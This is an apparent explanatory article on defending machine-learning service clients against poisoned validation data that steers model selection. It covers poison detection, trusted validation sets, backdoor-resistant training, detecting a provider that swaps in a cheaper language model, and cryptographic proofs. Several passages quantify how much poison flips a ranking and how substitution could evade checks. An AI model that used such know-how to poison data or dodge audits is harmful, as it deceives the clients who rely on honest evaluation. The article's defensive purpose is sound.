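With 10% poison, the classifier's accuracy is 55%. The standard deviation on 10,000 test samples is half a percentage point, so this is clearly above the 50% expected by chance. With 1% poison, the accuracy is 50.5%, which could easily be chance. The client should therefore also read the rows that the classifier most confidently assigns to the validation file, because obvious poison will be among them.

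The two files can also differ for innocent reasons. If the client splits the data by date, for example, the validation set is newer, and the classifier may detect a change in prices or seasons.

### Samples that most candidates get wrong

Once the provider has trained the candidate models, they can also help detect poisoning. In the earlier MOSHI example, poisoning 10% of the validation set more than tripled every candidate's loss. A client who had held back some training data and measured the candidates' loss on it would have noticed the difference.

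The client can look for the samples responsible by counting how many candidates misclassify each one. A sample that nearly all of them get wrong may be poisoned, mislabelled or just difficult, so a person should look at it. If every candidate gets a sample wrong, removing it can't change a ranking by accuracy. Removing samples that *most* candidates get wrong is riskier, because it discards the successes of any candidate that is better than the others on hard cases, and that candidate may be the best choice.

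The count also misses the most efficient poisoned samples, which C classifies correctly and only its closest rivals get wrong. To look for these, the client can compare the candidates' losses on each sample with their running times. A large group of samples on which slower models do much better is suspicious, but large models are often better on difficult samples even without poisoning.

### Splitting the data again

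Another option is to pool the training and validation data and split them again at random. This spreads the poisoned samples across both sets, as the commercial services' default random splits do. If the client has 40,000 training samples and 10,000 validation samples, only about a fifth of the poisoned samples stay in the validation set. An attacker who needed about 196 ideal samples to erase A's two-point lead over C then needs about 980.

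Pooling the training and validation data moves most of the poisoned samples into the training set, where they may damage the candidate models. It therefore makes sense only if the client trusts both files equally. If the training data comes from a more reliable source, the client can ignore the supplied validation file and set aside part of the training data for validation. This defeats MOSHI as published, because the attack can't alter training data. The only drawback is that fewer samples are left for training.

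The new split must also be unpredictable. If the client assigns rows by a hash of their content, a supplier who knows the rule can make tiny changes to a poisoned row until it lands in the validation set. If a tenth of the rows go there, this takes about ten attempts on average. Adding a secret value to the hash input prevents this.

### Hashes, signatures and pinned versions

Provenance controls let a client check where a dataset, such as a public one, came from and whether anyone has changed it.

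A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single label changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a secret key, so a client can check that the key's owner approved the file. Pinning a version means always requesting a specific revision of a dataset instead of the latest. If someone later takes over the publisher's account and uploads a poisoned revision, a client who pinned an earlier revision won't receive it.

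The hash should cover the labels and the assignment of rows to sets, as well as the images. If it covers only the images, an attacker can relabel them, or move images that suit C into the validation set, without changing any hash.

These controls show that the data hasn't changed since someone hashed or signed it, but not that it was clean at the time. A malicious publisher can sign a poisoned file, and a client who pins a poisoned revision will keep using it. The controls are therefore more useful against hosts, networks and later intruders than against the original supplier. They also help after an attack, because a client who knows which revision was poisoned can find every model selected with it.

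### How to build a trusted validation set

The client needs some data from another source to protect against a dishonest supplier. Checking the supplier's samples by eye may not be enough. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 professional data labellers and gave each 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images, of which 10% were poisoned. The labellers found about 92% of the poisoned samples in which only the label was wrong. When the attacker had altered only the image, they missed more than 86%, which is hardly better than guessing. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images.

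At those rates, inspection would reduce the share of image-only poison from 10% to about 9.5%. Larger pictures might be easier to judge. MOSHI's current samples should be easy to spot, but inspection would be a weak defence against better-disguised ones.

It is safer to collect new data from the setting where the model will be used and have two people label each example independently. The client should sample at random so that the data reflects the cases the model will handle, store the data where neither the supplier nor the provider can change it, and never use it for training.

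The size it needs to be depends on how close the candidates are. Let $D$ be the better candidate's lead in accuracy and $p$ the share of samples on which exactly one of the two is right. The number of samples needed to rank them correctly is about

$$n\approx z^2\,\frac{p-D^2}{D^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a 95% chance. In the earlier accuracy example, $D$ is 2 points and $p$ is 6%, so about 400 samples are enough. With the same $p$, a lead of 1 point needs about 1,600 and a lead of half a point about 6,500. Choosing among 180 close candidates would take more.

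A few hundred trusted samples can therefore reject a bad model but can't show which of two similarly accurate models is better. The client can rank the candidates on the large supplied set, then reject the top model if it does clearly worse than the others on the trusted set. This check would probably have exposed the hijacked model in MOSHI's digit experiment. It wouldn't stop an attacker who raises running costs by getting C selected instead of A, because C predicts almost as well.

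If the trusted set also serves as a reference for a poison detector, it has to be almost perfectly clean. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that found 99.95% of poisoned samples when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Ranking candidates by accuracy is much less fragile, because one bad sample in a set of 400 can change the lead between two candidates by at most half a percentage point.

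### Extracting clean samples from poisoned data

Some clients have no independent source of validation data. Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift for them, to pick out a small clean subset from a poisoned dataset. They assumed that a model trained on the clean part would do badly on the poisoned part, so Meta-Sift looks for the split in which a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other.

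Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1. A small network sets the weights from the samples' losses, and Meta-Sift adjusts this network and the model together. It repeats the process several times, applying random crops, rotations and blurring to the samples, and averages the weights. It then keeps the samples with the highest weights in each class.

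On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 samples, none of them poisoned, under all twelve attacks tested. Larger selections were less reliable. On a traffic-sign dataset, precision stayed high up to about 2,000 samples, or 5% of the data, when the attack altered only the images. *Q-Detection* (2025) calls Meta-Sift the state of the art but lists its heavy computation as a drawback. Zeng and colleagues report that it takes about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, which is short compared with the time needed to train many candidate models.

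Nobody seems to have used Meta-Sift on a poisoned validation set, where it would probably have two weaknesses. It assumes that most of the data is clean, so it can't help if the attacker replaces the whole set, as in MOSHI's main experiment. It also tends to keep easy samples, which have low losses. If A and C both classify nearly all of these correctly, the sifted set can't be used to tell which is better. It would be more useful for training a detector than for ranking the candidates.

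Two later methods are also meant for training data. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a way for developers who adapt an existing model to pick out clean samples. The tests included four attacks designed to adapt to defences, and the method let through few poisoned samples for most attacks.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a handful of samples that an expert has verified, including some confirmed as poisoned. It compares every other sample with these and removes those that resemble the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. It measures resemblance with a network trained on a separate image dataset, so the poison can't influence the network.

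Given 20 clean samples and two poisoned ones, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 under three kinds of attack. Between a third and a half of the images it removed were clean, but these clean images made up less than 2% of the dataset. Meta-Sift found at most 105 poisoned images, although Han and colleagues used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, which it wasn't designed to do. On a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the poisoned images.

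The clean samples have to cover all the classes. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when the samples covered every class. They didn't test attackers who adapt to SAGE, for example by making the poisoned samples less alike. SAGE also needs two confirmed poisoned samples, so it suits a client who has already discovered an attack and wants to find the rest of the poison.

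### What the law and the standards cover

The European Union's AI Act mentions validation data in its rules on data quality but not in its duty to counter data poisoning. Article 10 requires that the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. It also requires attention to where the data came from. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires measures against attacks on "the training data set (data poisoning)". This matches the common use of the term, as in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which defines data poisoning as an attack on the training phase.

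The Act defines a validation set as either a separate dataset or part of the training dataset. Article 15(5) therefore arguably covers by name any validation rows that a service sets aside from a single uploaded file, but it doesn't name the separate file that MOSHI requires. However, the article's list of attacks isn't exhaustive, and the article also requires general resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's performance. It is less clear whether this includes making a system more expensive to run, because the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose.

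These duties can fall on the client in an MLaaS arrangement, because under the Act a company that has a system developed for it and sells it under its own name counts as the provider. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Two widely used references for security teams both emphasize training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy of attacks describes data poisoning as control over part of the training data. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has an entry for poisoning training data and another for compromising the AI supply chain, which is broad enough to include a tampered validation file. Neither appears to list model selection as a separate target, so a team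 that uses them as a checklist should add the selection stage.

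## Checking the chosen model and the provider

If poisoned validation data gets past every check, the client can still catch a bad choice by testing the chosen model before using it. This acceptance test has to use data and measurements that played no part in the selection.

### An acceptance test on fresh data

The test needs labelled samples from a different source than the validation data. The client can use the trusted set described in the previous section, but needs new samples if it has already used that set to rank or reject candidates.

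An accuracy of 88% may be excellent for one task and poor for another, so the client should run at least two other models on the same samples for comparison: the runner-up from the selection stage and a simple default, such as a small standard network trained with its usual settings. The default is useful because nobody used the validation scores to choose it, so poisoned validation data can't have affected the choice.

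Comparing the chosen model only with the runner-up can mislead the client. In the earlier MOSHI example, B won on the poisoned data, C came second and A, which should have won, came last. A client who compared B only with C would have found B faster and accepted it. It is safer to also include the candidate that needs the least computation, whatever its rank.

The number of samples depends on how small a difference the client wants to detect. Suppose two models differ in accuracy by $D=0.02$ and disagree, in the sense that exactly one of them is right, on a share $p=0.06$ of inputs. The formula from the previous section applies, but with a larger $z$. To detect the gap with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z$ is $1.96+0.84=2.80$, so

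$$n\approx 2.80^2\times\frac{0.06-0.02^2}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}170$$

About 400 samples were enough to rank the two models correctly with 95% probability. The larger number of samples is needed to show that the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

On 1,170 samples, the models would disagree about 70 times, and the better one would be right in about 47 of those cases. McNemar's test, a standard test for this situation, ignores the samples on which both models are right or both are wrong, and checks whether the remaining samples are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be. With 70 disagreements, the better model has to be right in at least 44 for the difference to be significant. If the client tested each model on separate samples instead, and their accuracies were 90% and 88%, it would need about 3,800 samples for each.

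A small test is likely to miss a real gap. With 200 samples, it would miss the two-point gap about four times out of five. The client should therefore decide in advance how large a shortfall it can tolerate, and accept the model only if the test rules out anything larger.

The client should measure the model's speed and energy use separately, on the hardware that will run it. The tests should use realistic inputs and the planned batch size. The client should discard the first few runs, then record both the typical prediction time and the times of the slowest 1% of predictions. To find the energy per prediction, the client can process many thousands of inputs, read the power meter, subtract the energy the idle machine would have used over the same period, and divide by the number of inputs.

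### Which MOSHI attacks the test would catch

Every attack on the full list of digit-recognition candidates selected the same model, which would fail the test on speed alone. If that model was barely trained, testing it on 20 new digits would also be enough to reject it, since it would get about two right.

The test would probably also catch the speech-recognition models chosen by the attacks that aimed for poor predictions, since these models had more than double the legitimate winner's loss. It is less clear whether the test would catch the image models that the same kind of attack chose on CIFAR-10. Their losses were 12 to 18% higher than the legitimate winner's, but we can't calculate how many samples the test would need without knowing the losses themselves and how much they varied between samples.

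Most of the remaining attacks on CIFAR-10 would pass a cost check because they barely raised the cost. An accuracy test would miss a model like C, and timing it would reveal the problem only if the client had something faster to compare it with or a time limit that it exceeded.

### Making cost part of the choice

It is better to set that limit before the selection than to discover the problem afterwards. If $T(h)$ is the measured running time of candidate $h$ and $\tau$ the longest time the client will accept, the rule becomes

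$$h^{*}=\arg\min_{h\,:\,T(h)\le\tau}L_{\text{val}}(h)$$

A limit of 25 milliseconds rules out C, however much of the validation data an attacker poisons. The attacker can then raise the client's bill only by getting B selected instead of A, which doubles the running time, whereas C would have quadrupled it.

The client can instead add a penalty for time and select the candidate with the lowest $L_{\text{val}}(h)+\mu T(h)$. This is more flexible but gives weaker protection. In the MOSHI example, poisoning 10% of the data gave A, B and C losses of 0.390, 0.349 and 0.388. A penalty of 0.002 per millisecond changes the scores to 0.410, 0.389 and 0.468, so the client still selects B. With a penalty of 0.005, the scores are 0.440, 0.449 and 0.588, and the client narrowly selects A. An attacker who can raise A's loss a little more would defeat this penalty too, whereas a fixed limit doesn't depend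 on the losses.

Within the limit, the attacker can still push for the slowest candidate or the worst predictor, or exploit anything the client forgot to limit, such as memory, energy or the length of a language model's answers. The attacker can also target the measurement. A model that stops early on easy inputs will look fast if the test inputs are easy, so whoever supplies those inputs can influence $T(h)$.

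The limit also needs protection, because an insider can change it in the job's configuration. Raising it to 50 milliseconds readmits C, and lowering it can exclude a slower model that was the only accurate one. The client should derive the limit from its budget and response times before it sees any candidates, and compare it with the limit in the configuration after the run.

### Backdoor resistance as a second objective

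The search can also optimize for security. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) uses hyperparameter search to find settings that make a model slower to learn a backdoor from poisoned training data.

Mithridates measures resistance to a backdoor by the share of the training data an attacker has to poison before the backdoor starts to work reliably, which it takes to be roughly the point where the backdoor's accuracy is halfway between its minimum and maximum. The client doesn't know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so Mithridates plants an artificial one that is especially easy to learn, with a pattern covering 5% of each input. Realistic backdoors use smaller or subtler triggers and should need more poison. An attacker could use a larger pattern, but one that large can usually fool an unmodified model, so the attacker wouldn't need to poison the training data.

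The method first finds good settings in the ordinary way and measures their resistance. It then plants twice the amount of poison that those settings could withstand and searches again, looking for settings that give high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the backdoor. The results, with the shares converted to approximate numbers of training samples, were:

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Poisoned samples needed before and after |
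|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 51 → 128 |
| RTE (text) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 10 → 39 |

Resistance to four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. These relative gains are large, but 16 images out of 50,000 is still very few for a supplier who controls the dataset. The method is more useful when many people contribute data and each can add only a little.

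Accuracy falls quickly as resistance increases. On CIFAR-10, a roughly ninefold increase in resistance lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and a hundredfold increase lowered it by 42. The resistant settings also did worse on a class with few training images, presumably because a model that ignores small groups of odd samples also ignores rare genuine ones. The second search also takes more computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 360 models in it, compared with 99 in the ordinary search.

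They assume a trusted training environment, and an attacker who could edit the validation data could interfere with both objectives. The second objective also gives an insider another setting to change. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, which is more than A's two-point lead over C in the earlier example. Someone who wanted A to lose could therefore propose giving resistance a little more weight, and would have a legitimate reason to offer.

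### A gate for model updates

Clients rarely select a model only once, because those with a working model will be offered new versions presented as improvements. Accepting one could replace a good model with a worse one. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) proposes a gate for accepting or rejecting such updates.

The usual rule accepts any update that scores better on the validation data. In Sunaryono's five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates accepted this way brought no improvement on separate data that had been set aside from the start. These false improvements made up 38 to 64% of accepted updates when the validation score rose by half a point or less, compared with 0 to 4% when it rose by more than two points.

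BRIDGE normally uses 1,800 labelled samples, split into three parts. It chooses the best update on two parts and tests it on the third, then repeats this so that each part is used once for testing. It combines the results and resamples them 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance. It accepts the update only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least about 95% of the resamples.

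This reduced the share of false improvements to between 0 and 1.7%, but the gate also accepted fewer worthwhile updates. Per 100 decisions on eleven new datasets, it accepted 24.9 updates that really gained more than half a point, compared with 59.5 for the usual rule. Simply holding back some samples to judge the chosen update gave similarly low error rates of 1.3 and 3.2% on those datasets, but accepted fewer updates. Using separate data to choose an update and to judge it therefore seems to matter more than the details of the gate.

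Of the updates that McNemar's test accepted, 12.0% were false improvements on the eleven new datasets and 34.8% were on synthetic tasks. Part of the reason is that the test assumes the client chose the two models before seeing the data. But using different samples to choose and judge the update only lowered the rates to 8.9% and 26.0%. The other likely reason is that McNemar's test compares accuracy, while the experiments judged success by weighted F1, which can fall when accuracy rises. The client should use a test for the measure it cares about.

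The evidence comes from one researcher's preprint, and nearly all of it concerns tabular data. Most of the updates changed the decision threshold or mixed three simple models. On twelve medical tasks, none of the 1,199 accepted updates was a false improvement. But these tasks came from only six sources, and across sources the advantage over the usual rule wasn't statistically significant.

BRIDGE protects against lucky results and wasn't designed to resist an attacker. As with cross-validation, random splitting leaves poisoned samples in every part of the data. Suppose the gate judges by accuracy, the current model and C are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 6% of samples. C then needs an apparent lead of about 1.5 points to pass. An attacker who can choose which samples to replace can create that lead by replacing only about 14 of the 1,800, provided the search proposes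 C each time. The gate is therefore best run on the client's own trusted data.

### Detecting a model swapped after delivery

A provider that hosts the model can pass the acceptance test with one model and then serve another. The usual motive is to save money by using a cheaper model, but a provider that bills by usage may prefer a more expensive one.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect a substituted language model when clients can reach it only through the provider's interface. Most did badly when the substitute was a compressed version of the promised model, with its weights stored at lower precision. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions' answers apart were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also barely differed. One 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and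 its compressed version scored 77.8%.

A provider can also hide a larger change by recognising benchmark questions and sending only those to the real model, or by mixing answers from the real model and a substitute. In the experiments, a statistical test that compared the distributions of answers lost nearly all its power when only 20% of them came from the substitute. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work, because different providers' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the model, even with random sampling turned off. Token probabilities reveal more, but many providers don't disclose them.

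A more recent test, *API-TAIL* (2026), is better at detecting when a provider uses a different model for only some of the answers. It looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the promised model under any of a range of honest settings. On 26 honest services, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A single alarm therefore isn't proof of fraud, and a client who audits every month can expect an occasional false alarm.

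A client with a custom classifier has an easier task. It can save the model's outputs on several hundred private inputs during the acceptance test, then send the same inputs again later among its normal traffic. If the provider still uses the accepted model, the outputs should be nearly identical. A change in response time could also suggest a different model. The client has to keep the inputs secret and make them look ordinary, or the provider could recognize them and use the accepted model only for those inputs.

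Trusted hardware offers stronger evidence by running a program in a protected area of the processor and signing a statement of which code and weights it loaded. Cai and colleagues found that using trusted hardware reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. This evidence is useful only if the provider offers it and the client trusts the hardware's maker.

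The protected area can also run a small checking model instead of the full one. *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the small model learns to imitate the main one, and a detector looks for suspicious differences between their outputs. The system identified attacks with up to 98% accuracy. It helps against a server that alters predictions, but not if the selection stage picked the wrong model, because the small model learns to imitate that one.

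### Proofs that a reported score is genuine

A client who can't run the model may have to trust its reported score. Cryptography offers an alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to evaluation scores. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights, which fixes the model without revealing it. For each test sample, the provider proves that a model with that hash gives the stated output. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score, or the provider can combine them into one proof that reveals only the score.

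The client can also use the same hash to detect whether the provider later substitutes another model. The client can pick any past prediction and demand a proof that the accepted model produced it. The provider can return predictions immediately and prove them later. If the provider used another model for 10% of predictions, 30 randomly chosen challenges would have about a 96% chance of catching it.

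In 2024 these proofs were practical only for very small models. The second column below gives South and colleagues' proving times for one prediction, and the third multiplies them by 10,000:

| Model | One prediction | 10,000 validation samples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, 3,600 parameters | 0.3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Small image network, 19,800 parameters | 3.1 seconds | 8.6 hours |
| Small language model, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes | 322 days |

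Proving the scores of 180 candidates, each the size of the image network, would take one machine about 65 days. Memory was an even tighter limit, since making proofs for the language model required a 219-gigabyte file. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that the same toolkit ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine while handling parts of fairly small language models. *NanoZK* avoids this by proving each layer separately.

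Costs have since fallen sharply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a language model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, using one graphics card. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer and costs about 6.4 cents, so proving a model's answers to 1,000 test questions of that length would cost about $64. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which the model uses 16 billion for each token.

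Sable has drawbacks as a check on a commercial provider. Each proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to verify. The proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but both systems require the provider to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In one test of Sable, that version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86% of positions.

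### Proofs of training

Proving one model's score doesn't establish that the provider picked the best model. The provider could leave a better candidate out of the comparison, or train it badly on purpose. A full proof would have to cover the list of candidates, the training of each, their validation losses and the final choice. No published system appears to do all this, although some cover parts of it.

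*VeriLoRA* (2025) lets a provider prove that it fine-tuned a model, meaning that it adapted an existing model by training a small number of added weights. Generating a proof took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than 4 seconds. Preparing the cryptographic commitments took longer than generating or checking the proof. If every update of the weights needs its own proof, 1,000 updates of the larger model would take about 69 hours, not counting the commitments.

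*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its performance figures are estimates made by adding up measurements of single operations. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves only that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset. It takes less than a second for a model with 32 layers.

Other research tries to verify that a model is close to the best available without repeating the search. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) consider a client who has some labelled samples of its own and can question a provider it doesn't trust. Even if the provider lies, the client should accept a model only if its error is within a small margin of the lowest possible in a given class of models.

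For some classes of models, checking a provider's proof that a model is good takes provably far fewer samples than finding a good model. For others, it takes almost as many. These classes are simple mathematical functions, not neural networks, so the result suggests what may be possible but doesn't give clients a tool they can use today. A client that can run all the candidates doesn't need such a proof, because it can rank them on its own samples.

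### When a valid proof supports the wrong winner

Most of these proofs show only that the provider carried out a computation correctly on a particular file, which may be poisoned. Faster computers won't fix this weakness. In the MOSHI example, an honest provider could correctly prove that B has the lowest loss on the supplied validation set, and the client would still get the wrong model.

South and colleagues make the general point that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The same applies to proofs of training, because a proof that a model came from an authorised dataset is only as good as the check that led someone to authorise that dataset. It also applies to trusted hardware, which could certify that a selection program ran unaltered on poisoned data.

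Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the problem because their client draws its own samples. A client can get some of the same benefit from ordinary proofs by supplying the test data itself. The provider should commit to a hash of its model before seeing this data, since it could otherwise train or choose a model to suit the data. With the proof and its own fresh data, the client doesn't have to trust the provider's arithmetic or the validation set.

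### Contracts that change the incentive

A client who only wants to stop a provider from profiting from a slow model has little use for proofs, because the contract can do that more cheaply. In the earlier case of ten million predictions a day, A needs about 28 machine-hours and C about 111. Suppose a machine-hour costs the provider $2. If the client pays for the machine-hours plus a 20% margin, the provider earns about $11 a day with A and $44 with C. If the client instead pays a fixed $10 per million predictions, the provider earns about $44 a day with A and loses about $122 with C.

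A fixed price also gives the provider a reason to check the validation data, but it doesn't deter an outside attacker who wants to harm the provider.

A fixed price creates the opposite incentive, because the provider gains from any model that is cheaper to run, however badly it predicts. A fixed-price contract therefore needs a minimum accuracy, measured on samples that the client controls, and a maximum response time. It should also let the client repeat the acceptance test without notice and make the provider pay for a new selection if the model fails.

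With a fixed price per token, a provider can still earn more by choosing a language model that writes long answers. With a fixed price per request, the provider bears the cost of the extra length, but it might then cut answers short, so the client also has to test whether they are complete.

If the provider insists on billing by consumption, the client can ask for the validation loss and measured running time of every candidate model, and for the right to choose a different one.
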